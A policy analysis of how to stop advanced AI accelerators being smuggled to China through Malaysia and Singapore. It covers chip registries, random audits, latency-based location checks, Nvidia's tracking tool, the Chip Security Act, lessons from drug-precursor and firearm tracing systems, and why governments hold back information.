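Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS bring the scattered serial numbers together in a central registry that also lists each chip's owner. Ideally it would cover re-exports from other countries as well as exports from the United States, but they accept that some foreign companies and governments may not cooperate.

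*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement among states, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits.

A registry would need reports from several kinds of company to trace the thirty servers in the earlier example all the way to the rack.

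| Event | Who could report it | What the entry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Server builder | Server number and the board numbers inside |
| Sale or resale | Seller | Serial numbers, buyer and date |
| Export | Exporter or freight forwarder | Serial numbers, destination, permit and air waybill |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Address and rack |
| Repair, replacement or scrapping | Data-centre operator | Old and new board numbers |

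The entries should include the serial numbers of boards as well as servers. Thirty servers with eight chips each contain 240 accelerators, and a smuggler could remove those and leave the cases behind. A record of only the server numbers would not show that the accelerators were gone.

Repairs would not create much paperwork. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that technicians at a US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 processors a year. At that rate, the owner of 240 accelerators would replace about one a year, so a report of forty broken ones would need a good explanation.

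A registry still contains only what companies report. Avellar and Grunewald would test it by asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime.

If a buyer has secretly sent half of the 240 accelerators to China, five random requests would have about a 97% chance of including at least one missing accelerator. If only 24 were gone, ten requests would have about a 66% chance. The method is therefore good at detecting large diversions and less reliable for small ones.

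It would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip or a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A return request could also come too late to recover the servers. If they left for China before BIS drew the sample, the test would only reveal the loss.

Who can check the registry would matter as much as what it records. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, BIS or accredited auditors would choose the chips to test. But a Malaysian customs officer who opens a crate at Kuala Lumpur airport also needs to check the chips inside, preferably before the flight leaves. The officer could enter a serial number and learn only whether the registry lists that chip at a Malaysian data centre. A match would be a reason to hold the crate and call the operator, but it wouldn't reveal the price or the rest of the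 customer's order.

Searching a registry for a chip's serial number resembles the hit/no-hit searches that European financial intelligence units use. Matching would be easier in one way because a serial number has no alternative spellings. But serial numbers often follow a pattern. If the registry shared its list in coded form, someone who knew the pattern could try every possible number and work out which ones were listed. It would be safer to keep the list on one server, limit how many searches each user can make, and log every search.

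### How a delay limits distance

A location check uses the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Because the signal travels there and back, only half of the round-trip time counts towards the distance.

Greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the registry lists an accelerator in Kuala Lumpur, about 315 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore, and the accelerator's reply takes 5 milliseconds.

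(5 ÷ 2) × 200 = 500 kilometres

The accelerator could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight fibre. Part of the route could be a radio link, so a cautious checker might use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 750 kilometres, which still rules out Hong Kong.

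A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. With a 30-millisecond reply, the fibre calculation would give a maximum distance of 3,000 kilometres, so the chip could be in Hong Kong, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow or indirect connection. Equipment delays add to the measured time and enlarge the possible area. Using several trusted servers can narrow it, because the chip must be close enough to all of them.

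The method can also be too imprecise to detect a border crossing. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, or roughly a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. Some data centres in Johor, Malaysia, are closer than that to sites in Singapore. A check might confirm that a server was near Singapore without showing whether it had crossed into Malaysia.

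Sending the reply through a computer in Kuala Lumpur would not make an accelerator in Shanghai look close, because the measured time would still include the signed answer's trip from Shanghai. But a smuggler could benefit if the checker allowed a lot of extra time for slow connections. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually direct fibre links could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that someone who took over a trusted server could falsify its measurements. They recommend dense networks of trusted servers near high-risk places and a registry that ties each chip to a location.

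Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100.

Location checks don't work while a server is in a crate, because an accelerator needs power and a network connection to receive a message and sign an answer. If it doesn't respond while in an aircraft or a warehouse, that doesn't show whether it is going to Kuala Lumpur or Hong Kong. A smuggler who sends servers on straight after delivery, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, could therefore move them before the first location check is due.

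A deadline for the first check would help somewhat, because a server that ends up in China may never answer, and the missing reply is likely to be the warning. If the registry expected the thirty servers to answer from Kuala Lumpur within 30 days of delivery, officials would know that something was wrong when the deadline passed without a reply. They could then refuse the buyer's next order, but the first shipment would already have been gone for a month.

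### Nvidia's location tool

Nvidia already sells into the markets where these checks would matter most, and customers can use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the records are used in BIS audits and the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

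Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation feature only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin processors. This would leave out the many H100s already in use. A location check also can't show who is renting a chip, so a Chinese company could rent a server in Malaysia and every check would still come back normal.

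The requirement would have covered a cloud company like Megaspeed, but not necessarily a business that says it will use the servers itself or a reseller that keeps them in a warehouse. Someone planning to divert servers would have a reason to pose as one of these buyers.

Some resellers seem willing to accept Fleet Intelligence if it speeds up sales. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would promise to install it if that helped customers get approval. He was more worried about the November licence rules, which he said added work for honest customers who had already passed screening (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

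### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main parts of the committee's text. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal experience, but the quoted passages are clear enough to show what the bill would require.

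The Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. It could be software, hardware, or a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site, so Commerce could meet the requirement without making any chip respond to a location signal.

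How often servers are checked would affect how soon anyone noticed one was missing. A daily location check could reveal the loss the next day. With an inventory every six months, a buyer could send servers to China the day after a count and have almost half a year before the next one.

Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, or when there was evidence of tampering. The rule would allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

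A separate part of the Act would give Commerce two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any it considered appropriate. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, but a stronger one might not come until late 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow and notes that the 2025 version gave Commerce only 180 days for the basic mechanisms. She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

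As Rehman also points out, the bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Commerce would not have to create this record, but if it did, the record could become a registry.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected to the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

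Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool is better evidence than a private conversation, and suggests that at least one company considers some form of tracking workable on its newer chips. It doesn't prove that every manufacturer can do the same, or that a skilled smuggler couldn't defeat the checks. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, which would be checked before the chip could connect.

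Supporters have tried to attach the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them in the defence package, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

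House Republicans then published a text of the defence bill. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. It would also make Commerce refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies from China, Russia and other listed countries. The agency's short report does not mention location checks. The bill still needs final votes and the president's signature.

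### Who would receive the alert

The Chip Security Act's reporting passage directs warnings to BIS but doesn't mention the country where the chips were last seen. Nvidia's announcement mentions audits by BIS but no role for other governments. Malaysia would therefore learn of a missing server only if BIS, Nvidia or the data centre decided to tell it.

Reporting through the operator and BIS could waste the few days in which the warning is most useful. Suppose eighty of the 240 accelerators in Kuala Lumpur stop responding. The operator gets a week to look for a fault and then reports to BIS, which takes another week to decide whether to contact Malaysia. By the time Malaysian customs hears about the missing accelerators, a smuggler could have flown them to Hong Kong, about four hours away, and sold them.

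A faster system would send an alert with the serial numbers to BIS and Malaysian customs at the same time. Customs officers could then look for those numbers in outgoing cargo while the operator checked its network. The alert would give officers enough reason to open a crate, though it would not prove diversion.

One accelerator that stops responding could simply have failed, but eighty in one week would be hard to explain as ordinary failures when the normal rate for 240 is about one a year. A power cut or a broken cable could still cause a false alarm by taking a whole data centre offline. In that case the operator could bring the accelerators back online so that they respond again, which it could not do if it had shipped them abroad.

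Malaysia could get these warnings without waiting for Congress by requiring data centres on its territory to send the trade ministry the same alerts they send to Nvidia or BIS. Malaysia already requires notice of suspected misuse, but that rule relies on somebody admitting a suspicion. An automatic alert would depend only on whether the chip responded.

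## Warning and tracing systems for drug precursors and firearms

Governments already track two other kinds of legal goods that often end up with criminals. They warn each other before companies ship drug precursors, the chemicals that traffickers need to make illegal drugs, so the exporting country can still stop the shipment. They also trace guns to the first buyer after police recover them, but a trace usually begins years after the sale.

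### Giving notice before a chemical leaves

Most precursors have ordinary uses. Drug companies make aspirin with acetic anhydride, for example, and traffickers make heroin with it. The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking requires exporting countries to tell an importing country about shipments of such chemicals before they leave, if the importing country has formally asked them to.

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, runs a website for pre-export notices called PEN Online. According to INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025), 122 governments had asked to receive the notices by November 2024. Vietnam, which is on some of the routes for diverted chips, was one of three governments that asked that year.

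Suppose a German company wants to sell ten tons of acetic anhydride to a company in Vietnam. The German authorities post a notice with the names of both companies, the chemical, the quantity, the departure date and the expected point of entry. Vietnamese officials can check whether the buyer exists, whether it is allowed to import the chemical and whether it normally needs that much. If they object, the German authorities can hold the shipment while both sides find out more.

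The convention requires notice before export but sets no minimum period. Australian exporters must file at least five working days ahead, according to the Office of Drug Control's *Pre-export notification*. INCB asks importing governments to respond "in a timely manner, where necessary", without setting a deadline. By comparison, a US exporter of AI servers may file its declaration as little as two hours before the flight.

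In the year to 1 November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices. Officials in 169 countries and territories had access to the system, and those in 145 of them used it almost daily. The volume was similar in 2025, when UN News (2026) reported over 34,000 planned shipments.

### Objections and unread notices

Importing countries objected to 8% of the notices, or about 2,750 shipments, up from 5% the year before. Most of the objections were administrative, and most of the shipments went ahead later when nobody found evidence of a crime. The system must therefore have stopped far fewer than 2,750 real diversion attempts.

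In March 2025, officials used PEN Online to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. The chemical had come under international control only in December 2024. A warning system can therefore start catching shipments of a newly listed item within months, which would matter for AI chips because new models come out often.

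But notices help only if governments read them. INCB says governments have viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 sent since 2006, which leaves about 75,000 unread. INCB is most worried about importing authorities in Africa, some of which have registered but don't check their notices regularly.

Goods can also disappear before they reach the country that received the notice. France notified Libya of a shipment of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which traffickers use to make methamphetamine. INCB found the shipment suspicious and, after meetings with the countries involved, concluded that someone had probably diverted it inside the European Union. Checking the Libyan buyer would not have been enough to protect the shipment in transit.

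Importing governments also give INCB estimates of how much of certain precursors their countries legitimately need in a year. If the notified shipments approach or exceed the estimate, INCB asks for an explanation. By November 2024, 185 governments had provided at least one estimate. However, more than 45 had never updated figures that were over ten years old, and some governments had set their estimates unrealistically high.

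The same idea could work for chips, with data-centre power capacity as the limit. An official who had Thailand's planned capacity on file could have compared it with the power the Super Micro buyer's servers would need, and questioned the order before the first aircraft left. Someone would have to keep the figure current, because data-centre capacity can grow much faster than a country's need for cold medicine.

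No equivalent of the 1988 convention covers AI chips, so the closer model may be PEN Online Light, which INCB opened in October 2022 for chemicals that the convention doesn't cover. Exporting countries use it voluntarily, and a wider range of agencies can take part. In its first two years, 15 governments sent almost 1,700 notices to 66 countries and territories, and the importing countries objected to about 13% of them. Countries will evidently warn each other without a treaty duty, but they did so only about one-fortieth as often as through the main system.

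### Reporting incidents through PICS

When officers seize a precursor or find a suspicious shipment, they can report it through INCB's Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS). About 700 active users at 325 agencies in 130 countries and territories use the system to share what they found, how the smugglers hid it and which companies were involved. Investigators use these reports to link cases and trace shipments to their source.

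The worldwide customs seizure database omits company names. If a system like PICS had existed for chips, Malaysia could have entered the forwarder's name after its June 2026 seizure, and officers in Vietnam or Thailand could then have looked for the same company before the October shipment. More than 230 of the roughly 500 PICS incidents in the year to November 2024 took place at airports or at mail and parcel facilities, so many PICS users already do the kind of work needed to find servers.

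The reports also show how traffickers adapt. They covered 147 substances that year, and only 18 were under international control. Many of the others can replace a listed chemical or be converted into one by a simple reaction. This suggests that the controls make listed chemicals harder to get, but also that the mandatory notices don't cover most of the substances in the reports. Chip smugglers have fewer ways to adapt. They can ship accelerators as loose boards or use an older model below the limit, but they can't invent a substitute for a B200.

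INCB knows of precursor shipments that countries stopped on evidence of diversion but did not report to it, even though the convention calls for them to share this information. Malaysia's decision to withhold the origin and destination of the October servers therefore has precedents in the precursor system, which is much older and backed by a treaty.

### From a gun's serial number to its first buyer

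The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces guns for police in the United States and abroad. The Gun Control Act of 1968 makes this possible by requiring makers and importers to mark each gun with a serial number, and licensed dealers to record whom they bought it from and sold it to. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes the steps in a trace.

Police submit the gun's markings through a website called eTrace. Staff first check the description, which is wrong for about 30% of guns, and can usually correct it. They then search existing records, including reports that dealers must file when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. If that search finds nothing, they ask the maker to name the wholesaler, then ask the wholesaler to name the shop. The shop looks up the form the buyer filled in. Each company has 24 hours to answer.

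A routine trace takes seven to ten days on average, and an urgent one can take a few hours, according to ATF. *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that ATF's tracing centre received 654,879 requests that year. More than 10,500 agencies use the system, including 56 in 52 foreign countries, according to ATF's *eTrace*. Foreign agencies get access by signing a memorandum of understanding, which is much easier to negotiate than a legal assistance treaty.

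ATF traces guns without a central list of gun sales, which Congress has forbidden it to create. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), some large makers and wholesalers let the agency search their electronic records by serial number only, and the data stays with the company. Nvidia, Dell and Gigabyte could offer governments the same kind of search for AI chips. A customs officer with a seized server could then learn the first buyer's name without waiting for Congress to create a chip registry.

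American gun dealers that close must send their records to ATF within 30 days, and staff used those records to complete 46% of the traces requested in 2022 and 2023. Chip resellers can also disappear, especially if they were set up for a single deal. A reseller in Malaysia or Hong Kong has no duty to leave its sales records with a US agency, so investigators may never be able to trace its chips any further.

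### Why traces stop early

ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that the agency identified a purchaser for 79.8% of the guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023. ATF also publishes a higher completion rate, 84% for 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once it has confirmed the maker or importer. By that standard, the trace of a server found in Shanghai would be complete once Gigabyte was confirmed as the maker, even if the buyer was still unknown.

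Finding the purchaser often doesn't explain how the gun reached a criminal. US federal law doesn't require a private owner who resells a gun to keep a record of the sale, so the records normally end with the first person to buy it from a shop, though they can resume if that person sells it back to a dealer. In 2022 and 2023, police found the gun with its purchaser in only about 13% of successful traces. In another 31%, police had not linked the gun to anyone. For guns recovered in 2023, the median time between the last known purchase and recovery was 2.9 years, long enough for several private sales.

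Firearm tracing works much less well across borders. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered Outside the United States and Traced by Law Enforcement* covers 165,874 trace requests from 2017 to 2021, only 27% of which led to a purchaser in the United States. Excluding guns that had never been in the country raises the rate to about 34%. Attempts to trace a server could fail for similar reasons.

| Result of a foreign gun trace | Share | Nearest equivalent for an accelerator |
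|---|---|---|
| ATF identified a US purchaser | 27% | The maker names the first buyer |
| The gun was never made in or imported into the US | 22% | Rare, since US companies design most restricted chips |
| Police sent an incomplete or invalid description | 18% | Someone copies a serial number wrongly |
| The trail led to a foreign dealer after a lawful export | 10% | Gigabyte's trace to a Malaysian customer |
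| The serial number was incomplete or removed | 8% | A smuggler removes or swaps the label |
| A dealer's record was missing | 6% | A reseller's invoice says only "30 servers" |

The remaining guns were mostly too old to trace or had belonged to a government agency. Traces of accelerators would probably lead most often to a foreign dealer, because nearly every diverted server is first sold to or through a foreign company. ATF's power to demand an answer from a dealer within 24 hours comes from the dealer's US licence, so it generally ends at the US border, where chip investigators also lose the trail.

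Even licensed gun businesses don't always keep good records. ATF inspected 8,472 of them for compliance in fiscal year 2025 and found no violations at 54%. The most common violation was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns bought and sold. Chip resellers outside the United States don't face comparable inspections, and their records are probably worse.

Investigators can still learn a lot from incomplete traces if they compare many of them. In 2023 an Atlanta gun dealer reported that young men were paying cash for large numbers of military-style guns. Investigators traced about 116 guns, which led them to more dealers and people buying on behalf of others, and eventually to a group that smuggled guns into Mexico. Prosecutors charged nine people. ATF (2026) chose this successful case for a leaflet defending its tracing centre, so it may not be typical. But the same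 approach could show that servers from several seizures had all passed through one Malaysian customer.

### Matching stolen guns through iARMS

ATF can trace only guns that were made in or imported into the United States. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs iARMS, which covers illicit guns from anywhere. Police enter guns reported lost, stolen or smuggled. If officers elsewhere seize one, they can notify the country that recorded it, according to INTERPOL's *iARMS* (2017). Countries can also send and answer trace requests through the system, and both sides can monitor a request's progress.

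According to INTERPOL's *Illicit Arms Records and tracing Management System (iARMS)*, the iARMS database has more than 1.5 million records and has produced over 5,000 matches. The ratio of about one match for every 300 records isn't a success rate, because many of the recorded guns may never have been found. A fair measure would compare the matches with the number of searches police made.

iARMS depends on someone reporting a gun missing. A gun owner whose pistol is stolen has good reason to call the police, but a company that secretly sold its servers to China will claim it still has them. A chip version of iARMS would need another source of reports, such as failed inspections or accelerators that stop responding to location checks. It could then alert a customs officer in any member country who scanned a missing board's serial number.

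### How accelerators differ

| | Drug precursors | Firearms | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many chemical companies; 65 countries and territories sent export notices in a year | 21,367 licensed makers in the United States alone | A few chip designers and a larger group of server builders |
| Value | Often cheap, sold in bulk | Usually hundreds of dollars each | Around $400,000 for some eight-chip servers |
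| Identification | A laboratory can identify the chemical, but it has no serial number | Serial number on the frame | Serial numbers, and a secret key inside newer chips |
| Agreement on what is illegal | Nearly worldwide, under a treaty | Gun laws vary, but most countries punish smuggling | The United States and some partners restrict sales to China |
| Does the destination want diversion stopped? | Usually | Usually | China does not enforce the US restrictions |

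The differences in the first three rows make accelerators easier to trace. Because so few companies make them, an investigator may need only one or two calls to find the first buyer. Their high price also makes careful records affordable. If a clerk's time costs $50 an hour, an hour of record-keeping adds about 0.01% to the cost of a $400,000 server and 10% to the cost of a $500 pistol.

People increasingly make guns at home from parts or kits, usually without serial numbers, which makes the guns harder to trace. According to *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach*, reported recoveries of these guns in crimes rose by almost 1,600% between 2017 and 2023. Chip investigators don't have this problem, because nobody can make an advanced accelerator at home.

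The last two rows are a bigger obstacle, because both existing systems rely on help from the country where the goods end up. Mexico sent 59% of the foreign gun-trace requests from 2017 to 2021. Its police had the guns and wanted to know who was supplying them. Police in Shanghai have no similar reason to send a server's serial number to Nvidia. A news organisation found the serial numbers in the Gigabyte case, but governments can't rely on that happening regularly.

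PEN Online would have the same problem on the last leg, into China. If Malaysia notified China of a shipment of accelerators, Chinese officials could check the buyer, find that it was a real data centre and raise no objection. China does cooperate on drug precursors. It sits on the INCB task force that steers international operations against precursor trafficking, and in May 2024 it added 24 substances to its list of chemicals that exporters may ship to certain countries only with a letter of non-objection. But it has no comparable interest in keeping accelerators away from its own companies.

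An advance notice would be more useful earlier in the route, when the chips are shipped from the United States or Taiwan to Malaysia. Malaysia has already asked for the names of companies importing advanced chips, so its officials would probably read the notices and could check whether the buyer had a data centre. They would still need to monitor the servers after delivery.

Tracing could also start in Malaysia, where customs seized 102 servers in June and October 2026. If the servers still have their original serial numbers and the makers answer trace requests as quickly as American gun dealers must, Malaysia could learn the first buyers' names within days. It could then check what other servers those companies had bought and whether those were still in the country.

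## Why governments withhold information

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of chip importers, which appear in US licence applications and export declarations. US law makes both kinds of document confidential but lets the commerce secretary release them. Whether Malaysia gets the names therefore depends partly on what US officials think they would gain or lose by sharing them.

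### What US law allows

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, bars "public disclosure" of licence applications, BIS's decisions on them and evidence from its investigations, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The same rule covers information that another government supplies under an international agreement.

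Sending a confidential list to Malaysia's trade ministry is probably not public disclosure in the ordinary sense, but the section leaves this unclear. Its rules on sharing mention only American bodies. Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange information with each other, and other federal agencies can receive it case by case. Senior members of the relevant committees of Congress can demand it. The section gives foreign governments no similar right, so a cautious BIS lawyer might want the secretary's approval before answering a request from one.

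Export declarations have stricter protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, only authorised federal agencies may use them, and an official who discloses one without permission faces civil penalties. Agencies may analyse declarations for possible violations of foreign criminal law, but they can release the data only if the secretary or a delegate decides that doing so is in the national interest.

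A US exporter may not give its official export filing to a foreign government for any purpose, so Super Micro could not have given its filings to the Singapore police. But the rule doesn't cover ordinary invoices, emails and serial-number lists, which would probably have been more useful to the police.

For arms exports, by contrast, the regulations on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its rules, contain a standing decision that giving information to foreign governments for law enforcement is in the national interest, so an official with records on a missile part doesn't need a new decision for each request. Another federal confidentiality rule, the U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure*, expressly allows officials to share some national security information with foreign government bodies. The commerce secretary could probably make a similar standing decision for AI chip diversion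 without waiting for Congress.

Trade secrets would still need protection. A federal employee who reveals a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime. A distributor's customer list can be valuable to its competitors, some of which may have close ties to a foreign ministry. BIS could reduce the risk by leaving prices out of the information it shares.

### Similar rules elsewhere

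Singapore and Malaysia both have official secrets acts modelled on British law. An official who passes on protected government information without authority can go to prison. A Malaysian customs officer therefore can't give BIS a suspect's name unless the officer's job or a superior allows it.

The European Union's customs code treats confidential business information as a professional secret. Customs services may share it with authorities outside the EU under an international agreement, if the other country protects the data adequately. A German customs officer could therefore send a reseller's records to a country with such an agreement, but might have to refuse to send them to a country without one.

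These rules all allow some sharing, but someone usually has to approve it. An official who discloses too much may lose their job or face prosecution, while one who delays a reply to a foreign government rarely faces any penalty. Delay is therefore safer for the official, even when the law permits an answer.

### Protecting sources and open cases

A tip can reveal who gave it. If only three people knew that a crate was in a certain warehouse, smugglers could infer from a customs raid there that one of the three had talked. The US sharing rules therefore make an exception for intelligence and law enforcement sources, even between federal agencies. An agency can sometimes protect an informant by giving a vaguer tip, naming only the week and the airport, for example, but officers then have more crates to search.

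Intelligence secrecy may have limited what governments shared in the Megaspeed case. Wong reports that US intelligence authorities suspect Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied the espionage allegations, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. If US agencies already held that suspicion in 2025, they had a reason to keep it from most people, including the Singapore police. Neither the US nor Singapore has said whether this affected what they shared.

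Investigators also worry about alerting suspects. Singapore asked for help with Super Micro in July 2025, eight months before US prosecutors charged three men linked to the company, one of them a co-founder. If investigators were already looking at those men, pressing the company to cooperate with Singapore could have prompted them to delete messages or leave the country.

This explanation is much weaker after 19 March 2026, when the indictment became public and the suspects knew about the case. Almost eight months later, Singapore said it had still received only limited help. Prosecutors might still have wanted to protect evidence for the trial or a wider investigation, but they no longer had to hide the case itself.

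Secrecy rules for grand juries, the panels that approve serious federal charges, may also have applied. If US prosecutors obtained Super Micro's records through a grand jury, they could not simply forward them to Singapore. A judge can allow disclosure to a foreign prosecutor for a criminal investigation if the US government requests it. This may have been possible here, since Singapore's prosecutors attended the July 2025 meeting.

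An open criminal case can restrict other US agencies too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce suspended its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. If that is right, a Singaporean officer's familiar contact at BIS might no longer have been able to help.

Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, declined to guess why the help had not come. She said law enforcement agencies "often have reasons" for providing or withholding information, according to AsiaOne. Teo spent eight years as a political office holder in the home affairs ministry, which oversees the police, so she had probably seen why agencies asked for information sometimes withhold it.

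But secrecy about a case is often a choice. The Departments of Justice and Commerce said in November 2026 that they don't usually comment on open investigations, then published dates and details of this one to correct "inaccurate information" in the press. If they could tell the public in 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, they could perhaps have told a few Singaporean officers earlier. Telling them was riskier in early 2025, when Alice Huang may not have known about the US inquiry, but the risk fell once BIS agents had interviewed her.

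### Singapore's position

Singapore has a practical reason for refusing to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The United States and China both control exports, and both trade heavily with Singapore. If Singapore enforced American controls, it would find it harder to refuse when China asked for the same treatment.

Singapore's government still treats US rules as relevant. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it expects companies in Singapore to take foreign export controls into account in their international business. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said he doesn't want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" to get around American controls. Singapore's reputation also matters commercially, since about 6,000 US companies operate there.

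Singapore's government can help with US enforcement without enforcing US rules itself. In November 2026, Wong said that Singapore could facilitate US checks on companies there, as it had done at Megaspeed in June 2025. He made the offer the day after the US announced its new licence rule (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

Site visits in Singapore would reach only a small part of the trade. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but companies used only 1% of the chips there, according to 2025 figures. Most of the rest went directly to other countries. Singapore often has the invoice and the company's address, but its police cannot enter the building where the server is. Wong acknowledged that the government does not have full information on where the chips end up.

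### Malaysia's position

Malaysia has more to lose from stricter enforcement because many of the chips are supposed to stay there. Approved investment in data centres and cloud computing grew from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM123.5 billion ($30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, which was 35.2% of all approved investment, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). The US was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion. China and Singapore each invested around RM38 billion.

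Teoh reports that industry participants estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. A government that asked every operator for its customers' names might therefore have driven away business that was lawful until the November rule.

Suspicion alone can also cut off a company's financing. One investment banker told Teoh that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". A Malaysian official who gives Washington the name of a data centre could therefore cost it its credit before anybody has proved an offence. Uncertainty also hurts honest operators. Bankers said that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. Better records could help honest companies show that their chips are still in their data centres.

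On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Six days later he said operators should comply with the new US rules. He planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

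Malaysia's government went further after the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Its investment agency had to tell operators not to host the seven companies, rent them space or provide them with services. One of the seven was Speedmatrix, which Johari had said two weeks earlier was not under investigation. Malaysia didn't announce any new evidence of its own against Speedmatrix in those two weeks, so the US listing probably prompted the change.

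### China's objections and countermeasures

China considers the US controls illegitimate. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the application of US law to business in other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. In these statements, neither ministry specified the measures or threatened companies in Malaysia or Singapore by name.

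China could already use its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 against such companies. The law forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue in a Chinese court. In May 2025 the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce US restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might be breaking the law.

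Suppose a Malaysian operator cancels a Chinese customer's lease because of the US rule. The customer could sue in China, and a judgment there would matter most if the operator had assets or business in the country. It is less clear whether the law would cover an operator that only gave BIS a list of serial numbers. The customer could argue that the list helped enforce the controls, while the operator could say that it had only answered a question about its own equipment.

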